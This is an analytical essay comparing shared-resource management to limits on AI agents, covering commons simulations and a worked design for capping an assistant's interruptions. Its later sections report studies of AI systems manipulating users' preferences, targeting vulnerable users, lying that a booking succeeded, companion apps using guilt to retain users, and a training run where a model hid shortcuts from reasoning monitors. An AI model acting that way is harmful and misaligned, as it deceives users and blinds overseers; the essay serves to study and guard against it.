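*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents restrain themselves when they share a resource. In the fishery version of its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, forever. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery is lost.

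| Model | Runs in which the fishery lasted 12 months | Average total catch per agent (tons, maximum sustainable 120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 109 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 56 |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 33 |
| All others | 0% | 20–32 |

Each figure comes from five runs. GPT-4o kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing but caught only 59% of what it could have. It did worse when Piatti and colleagues described the same problem as a shared pasture or a polluted river. Across all three versions, the shared resource survived in 53% of runs. When a selfish newcomer joined after three months, the survival rate fell to 33%.

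Overuse rose by 22% when the agents could not talk. Many of the weaker models did better when an added sentence told them that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups survived four months longer on average with this sentence. Piatti and colleagues present this as moral reasoning of the form "what if everybody did that?", but the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable catch, which they had often failed to work out for themselves.

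Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed which models succeed in the fishery and then tested groups that mixed two of them. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent always lasted the full year. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, only a third of the runs did, and with two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, none lasted beyond the first month. The careful agents could persuade the greedy ones to take less, but they couldn't talk until after the first harvest, which was sometimes too late.

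Later experiments have made the resource scarcer. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four agents a shared energy reserve that regrows along a logistic curve. The agents had to protect their own electricity supply and could not communicate. Agents from all three model families preserved the reserve as long as total demand did not exceed its maximum regrowth. When demand was 20% higher, they drew the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. A calculation showed that even self-interested users would have sustained it if they had given enough weight to their own later supply, but the agents, without being told to, acted as if they were impatient.

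GovSim and the energy experiment both give agents accurate readings of the resource, and the fish stock in GovSim's lake can double in a month. Public trust is harder to measure and may take years to recover, so success in these simulations would not show that agents can protect it.

Competition can also drive out careful agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies for shared-resource and similar games. They then let 512 simulated users copy users whose assistants earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that an agent instructed to respect a shared resource soon loses out to agents without that instruction. Voluntary restraint by one agency or company would therefore be a weak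 safeguard.

### Setting a total and dividing it

A total cap requires one body to estimate the common stock and set the combined harvest allowed for all agents. Their shares must add up to no more than that limit, so the average share must shrink as new agents join. If the number of agents doubles, the average share must halve.

The regulator also needs an indirect measure of trust, which can't be weighed like fish at a port. It might count wrongful decisions that an independent body overturns, and allow a fixed number across all agencies. But people who have lost trust may stop appealing, so the count could fall while trust is also falling. Cod catch rates similarly misled Canadian managers about the state of the stock.

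The buffer matters more when agents share one estimate. Suppose ten agents each calculate a tenth of the permitted harvest from their own estimate of the stock, with a typical error of 20%. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 6%. If all ten rely on the same survey or the same AI model, the total is typically off by 20%.

Dividing the total equally is simplest when the agents are alike. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) presents a learning algorithm in which each agent looks for the action that would be best for it if every agent took it. The agents learn only from steps in which they all happened to act alike. On a version of the GovSim fishery, groups of 5 and of 200 agents learned to take exactly 10 tons each from a full lake, which kept the lake productive all year. Ordinary learners requested more than 45 tons each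 and emptied the lake in the first month.

The method worked only when the agents agreed in advance on a common random sequence of actions to try. When five agents explored independently among eight catch sizes, the chance that all would try a size that none currently preferred was about one in a million per step. Bharadwaj and colleagues also assume that the agents have the same choices and interests and all run the algorithm, which does not detect or punish cheats. The method could suit a fleet of identical assistants, but a tax office and a hospital differ too much for "everyone does the same" to be a useful rule.

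Another way to divide the total is by past use, but that rewards the agencies that have done the most damage. Dividing it by need requires a political judgement about, say, whether faster benefit payments matter more than faster border checks. Disagreement over shares can make a cap fail even when scientists have calculated the total, as happened with mackerel.

Allocation is hardest when there is not enough for everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents sharing a GovSim lake write laws as computer code, vote on them and live under them. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round. When fish were plentiful, law-making raised the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, although this difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. When the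 lake could eventually feed only four agents, the share was 2.5% with laws and zero without.

The agents often proposed laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. In a separate test with a fixed proposal, 8% of votes favoured it when the preview showed which agent would have to leave, and 55% did when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. This supports agreeing on shares in advance, before anyone knows who will lose, as a harvest control rule does for the total catch.

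A common fund of 100 units raised survival under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, and almost all the surviving communities kept all five members. The fund could have covered the final shortfall of seven units a round for the whole game, yet 29 of the 40 communities failed. Compensation can make a cap easier to accept, but someone first has to pass a rule for paying it out.

### Enforcing the shares

Agents may be unwilling to police each other. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models avoided paying to punish others and took advantage of others' contributions more often.

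Making reports free can instead lead to false accusations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbots and a fishery. Half the agents in each simulation behaved badly because they had been trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or instructed to win by any means. Under the simplest rule, any report removed the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, agents trained on harmful material filed false reports against competitors, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

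In the fishery, the same agents mostly reported real offenders, because overfishing hurt them too. Agents told to win by any means filed so many false reports that most of the fleet was gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt's most dependable remedy gives each reporter a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of its reports that a checker has confirmed, f is the number the checker has rejected, and k sets how harsh the penalty is. Reports from unreliable agents count for less, and the checker investigates only when the reports against an agent carry enough weight. With k at 3, an agent without confirmed reports would fare as follows:

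| Rejected reports | Reliability | Confirmed reports needed to return to the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 36 |

This score falls much faster than it recovers, an asymmetry that Balepur's trust update lacks. The asymmetry is deliberate, so that an agent cannot make up for regular false reports with a few honest ones. The method ranked first or second among five methods in 11 of 12 settings. Another method, which removed any agent whose report the checker rejected, did best in several of the harshest settings but also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

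Enforcing a cap on lost trust would be harder, because an agency's wrongful decisions may be recorded in files that no other agency can read, whereas every agent in the simulated fishery can see what the others caught. An inspector would need access to those files and the power to reduce the agency's use of automation in steps. The only penalty in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations is removal, which might work for a contractor's software but not for an agency the government cannot do without, such as its tax office.

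## Building a buffered limit for a learning agent, and where the comparison fails

The design in this section is an illustration with invented numbers. A company gives its 5,000 employees an AI assistant that answers their requests and interrupts them with its own suggestions. The assistant earns reward whenever an employee accepts a suggestion. Each interruption uses up some of the employees' goodwill, meaning their willingness to tolerate more interruptions.

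We assume that goodwill behaves like the example fish stock, regrowing along the logistic curve with r = 0.4 a week, up to the 1,000 points it would reach if the assistant never interrupted anyone. We also assume that each interruption uses up 2% of the remaining goodwill. Ten interruptions per person per week would then be equivalent to fishing at the MSY rate, and goodwill would settle at 500 points. The designer aims for eight, 80% of that rate, which keeps goodwill at 600 points.

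### From an indicator to a cap

The designer needs an indicator of goodwill that the assistant can't easily keep high while goodwill falls. The share of suggestions that people accept is a poor choice, because the assistant can pick easy moments and patient people, much as trawlers kept up their catch rates by fishing dense groups of cod. Time spent is also a poor choice, and OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects it as a measure of success in favor of whether people did what they came to do and whether they return. But employees who need the assistant for their work will return even if they dislike it.

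So the designer has a team that plays no part in training the assistant ask 100 random employees directly, each week, whether they want the suggestions to continue. If 60% say yes, the reading is 600 points. At that rate, each employee gets the question about once a year, which matters because a survey is an interruption too.

The designer uses judgement to set the limit at 200 points, the level at which only one employee in five still wants suggestions. That 20% is within the range of 10–25% of the unfished level that Albertsen and colleagues suggested for fish stocks whose data show no clear breakpoint.

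The designer needs a second indicator to estimate σ, the typical error of the reading. Suppose the assistant occasionally asks people to renew its permission to make suggestions, and the designer also puts the share who agree on a scale of 1,000. The logarithms of the two readings typically differ by 0.42. If the readings are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each has a σ of 0.42/√2, or about 0.3. The ICES formula then gives a buffered limit of 328 points.

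More survey answers would narrow the buffer only a little. With 100 answers, sampling error contributes a σ of 0.2 near the limit, and the rest of the uncertainty comes from the gap between what people say and how they feel. Quadrupling the sample would reduce the total σ to about 0.24 and the buffer to 299 points.

The buffered limit serves as the trigger in a harvest rule that caps what the assistant may do:

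interruptions per person per week = 8, at a reading of 328 or more

interruptions per person per week = 8 × (reading − 200)/128, between 200 and 328

interruptions per person per week = 0, at 200 or less

A survey reading of 264 allows four interruptions. If goodwill is really at 200, the survey will read above 200 half the time and allow some interruptions, but it will allow all eight in only 5% of weeks.

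The rule caps interruptions rather than goodwill points to limit the harm from survey errors. If the designer instead let the assistant use up 16% of the *estimated* goodwill each week, a survey that read twice the true value would double the amount used, and goodwill would settle at 200 points while the survey showed a healthy 400. With a cap on interruptions, a reading that is too high can keep the rule from cutting back interruptions when it should, but it can't push the assistant past eight.

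### Testing, stopping and restarting

Before using the rule, the designer tests it against mistakes in the model. The table shows where goodwill settles if the assistant always makes eight interruptions a week and if it follows the sloped rule:

| What is wrong | Always eight (points) | Sloped rule (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 600 |
| Goodwill regrows half as fast | 200 | 310 |
| Half as fast, and the survey reads 30% too high | 200 | 247 |
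| Goodwill regrows a tenth as fast | 0 | 225 |
| A tenth as fast, and the survey reads 30% too high | 0 | 174 |
| Each interruption costs 12 points however little is left, and a bad week has reduced goodwill to 390 | 0 | 315 |

With the slope, the design still works when the growth rate is wrong by a factor of ten, which we could not expect of a fixed cap. It fails when the survey is also biased. These simple calculations leave out random variation, so the designer would still need a full management strategy evaluation.

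Random error would help in the failed case. At 174 points the biased survey reads 226 on average, but with a σ of 0.3 about a third of its readings would fall below 200 and stop the interruptions. The designer can use this by requiring the assistant to stay silent after any reading below 200 until the evidence for recovery is strong.

The strength of evidence needed for a restart depends on how often goodwill is surveyed. If goodwill stays at 200 points, a single reading has a 5% chance of exceeding 328, but over a year of weekly surveys, the chance that at least one does is 93%. Requiring two such readings in a row reduces the chance of a false restart to about 11%, and requiring three reduces it to 0.6%. These figures assume that errors are independent from week to week. A survey that always reads too high could cause a false restart under all three rules.

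Stopping is easier here than in many fisheries, since the assistant can stop making suggestions and still answer requests. The designer should still rehearse the shutdown. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, it first changed the model's instructions, which took effect quickly, and then needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version.

### The price of poor measurement and slow recovery

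In the next table, the limit stays at 200 points and only the measurement error changes. The last two columns apply when goodwill has fallen to 100 points and the assistant has stopped interrupting.

| σ | Buffered limit (points) | Chance per week of a needless cut at 600 points | Weeks to regrow from 100 to the buffer, r = 0.4 | Weeks to regrow, r = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 278 | under 0.1% | 4 | 32 |
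| 0.3 | 328 | 2% | 5 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 455 | 29% | 6 | 51 |
| 0.6 | 537 | 43% | 7 | 60 |

At a σ of 0.3, the assistant has to hold back needlessly about once a year. At 0.6, it does so in almost half of all weeks. The buffer is then above 500 points, so the assistant would have to hold back even at the level where goodwill regrows fastest. A designer with such a poor survey would do better to spend money on measurement than to adjust the rule.

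If goodwill recovers slowly, with r at 0.04, it regrows by at most 10 points a week, and the assistant can sustain less than one interruption per person per week. After a collapse to 100 points, goodwill takes about nine months to reach 328, instead of five weeks.

It also can't tell for a long time whether the wait is working. Goodwill grows by less than 4 points in the first week and takes 21 weeks to double from 100 to 200, while the survey is typically off by 30 points. Managers who see no improvement for months will be tempted to conclude that silence doesn't help and let the assistant start again.

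### A limit that nobody has measured

Everything so far assumes a logistic curve, but no one has established such a curve for goodwill, attention or trust. Fisheries scientists have decades of data on spawners and young, and they know why the two should be related, since the spawners produce the young. There is no comparable reason to expect people's tolerance for an assistant to regrow fastest at half its natural level.

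A defender of the design can answer that ICES also often has to set limits using poor evidence, and that the United Nations agreement requires provisional limits for little-known stocks.

That argument supports setting a limit, but it doesn't justify the 5% risk attached to it, because the buffer formula leaves out any error in the limit. If the designer thinks the true limit is probably between about 120 and 330 points, the limit itself has a σ of 0.5. Combining this with the survey error of 0.3 gives a total of 0.58, which raises the buffer from 328 points to 522. Accounting for uncertainty in the limit therefore uses up the whole productive range. The designer has to accept a risk well above 5%, find out more, or give up most of the interruptions.

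A simple experiment could supply some of the missing information. The company could stop interrupting a random group for four weeks and compare its answers with everyone else's. If r is 0.4, the share who want suggestions should rise from 60% to about 90%, a difference that a test with roughly 30 people in each group would usually detect. If r is 0.04, the share should rise only to 64%. Detecting that would take about 2,600 people in each group, more than the company employs, so the test would have to run for longer.

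If the share doesn't rise at all, goodwill isn't a stock in the fisheries sense, and the company would need to make better suggestions instead of fewer. The objection still holds for the limit itself, because a test that starts at 600 points can't show the level below which goodwill stops recovering.

### Users who react to the rule

Unlike fish, employees may know the harvest rule. Once they notice that low survey scores lead to fewer interruptions, some who like the suggestions will say no when they are busy. If a quarter of the willing employees do this, the survey will show 300 points of goodwill when the true level is 400, and the assistant will drop from eight interruptions a week to six.

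*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes the general problem, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. People respond to a system once it is in use, so the data change with its decisions. A σ estimated before launch may not apply afterwards.

Fisheries have this problem too, because fleets may misreport their catches, as Canada believed foreign boats did with cod. The standard remedy is to measure the stock with research surveys that don't depend on the fleets' reports.

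A simpler remedy for the assistant is to let every employee set their own maximum number of interruptions, so that nobody has to distort the survey to get some peace. Even an employee who answers no just to be left alone does want fewer interruptions, and the company loses only a few suggestions by believing the answer. This kind of error understates goodwill and so protects it. The assistant, however, has a reason to cause the dangerous kind, which makes goodwill look higher than it is.

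### An agent that can change its own reading

Making a quota depend on a research vessel's count doesn't raise the count. But the assistant talks every day to the people who answer the survey. If it can get them to say yes without treating them better, the rule that limits its interruptions stops working. When true goodwill is 200 points, a reading of 328, which is 64% too high, is enough to allow all eight interruptions.

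An agent can learn to change people without planning to, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and changing people may raise it more easily than serving them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Evans and Kasirzadeh, found that a simple Q-learning recommender learned to tamper with simulated users' preferences, according to Sparr's summary in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022). The simulation assumed that seeing opposing political views makes people more extreme. Sparr's own agents are weaker evidence that this can happen by accident, because he deliberately rewarded them for shifting beliefs.

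Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measured the effect more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. They then scored the users' choices twice, once by their tastes at the time and once by their initial tastes.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
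|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The agent that planned ahead had the most satisfied users but served them worst by their original standards. Elsewhere in the comparison with fisheries, a longer planning horizon protects the resource, but here it gives the agent time to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users' preferences would increase the agent's reward, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

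Even when the agent doesn't plan, it is hard to tell why a reading has improved. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that designers can't easily tell whether a recommender has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the recommender has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

Manipulation can also be concentrated on a few people, so that an average across users hides it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot. When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving well with everyone else.

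In the office example, a complete loss of goodwill among 2% of employees would lower the average from 600 points to 588, a drop too small for a weekly survey of 100 people to detect. In the experiment, even that small drop would not have appeared, because the users who were harmed gave good ratings. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the model and its original version.

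Real companion apps, chatbots marketed as friends or partners, show how an indicator can miss a tactic. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 goodbyes and found that the apps answered 37% of them with an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. In experiments, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, drove the increase.

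De Freitas and colleagues then showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it:

| The app's reply to a goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 43 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 48 |
| Presses the user to respond | 60 |
| Makes the user feel guilty of neglect | 70 |
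| Tries to hold the user back | 74 |

A survey about quitting would detect the last three tactics but not the hint about missing something, which was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation. An agent that learned from both activity and this survey would settle on that hint. But people rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so a question about manipulation would have detected them all.

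### What happened when Google's training penalised the wrong thing

Google reported a case in which training changed an indicator while the underlying problem grew. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

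*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model Google released.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related words in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning never mentioned | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

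Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned to score higher.

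A buffer based on a σ measured before training accounts only for random error, which is as likely to make an estimate too low as too high. But training keeps pushing the error in one direction for as long as it continues. No fixed margin is wide enough for that, so a larger buffer is the wrong response.

### Keeping the indicator honest

Google noticed the problem because it had a second indicator, the solutions themselves, which the model couldn't improve just by writing less about its shortcuts. The office design already has two indicators, so a better response is for the designer to compare them. By chance, one will be more than twice the other about one week in ten. The chance of the same one being more than twice the other for three weeks in a row is only roughly 1 in 4,000, so if that happens, the assistant should stop interrupting until someone has found the cause.

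Neither indicator should feed into the assistant's reward, but that isn't quite enough, because designers also learn from indicators. Suppose they try ten equally good versions of the assistant and keep the one with the best survey result. With independent errors and a σ of 0.3, the winner's result will typically be about 59% too high, which uses up nearly all of the buffer's 64% margin. Designers can avoid this by surveying a fresh group about the winner before trusting its score.

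They should survey people about the finished version as well as its parts. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes in the flattering GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery when combined.

Audits can find harm that doesn't show up in an average. If the assistant manipulates 2% of users, a random sample of 150 users has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor also has to recognise the manipulation in their conversations, and Williams and colleagues show how hard that can be. In another of their settings, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, met an error and learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. When another AI model filtered such lies out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter often failed to recognise as harmful.

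An auditor who checks outcomes is more likely to catch a problem than one who only reads conversations. For example, the auditor can check whether a booking exists, whatever the chatbot wrote. Goodwill has no such record, but the company can keep a random group of employees whom the assistant never interrupts. If the interrupted employees report more goodwill than this group, either the suggestions are very good or the assistant has influenced the answers, and an auditor should find out which.

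Testing on simulated people before launch also helps, though the simulation's predictions can be inaccurate. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on past behaviour and used it to evaluate recommenders. The model ranked them correctly, but it was least accurate for the agent that most needed checking, the unpenalised one that had trained on this model. It predicted a total score of 7.17 for that agent, when the true score was 3.36. For the penalised agent, it predicted 15.15, close to the true 15.52.

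These measures make it harder for the assistant to corrupt its own reading, but the reading is still less independent than a fish survey. Every indicator of goodwill depends on what people say or do, and the assistant can influence both. If the designer can't find two indicators that are likely to fail in different ways, a low fixed cap on interruptions is safer than a sloped rule. The cap won't respond when goodwill falls, but the assistant gains nothing by distorting a reading that the cap doesn't use.
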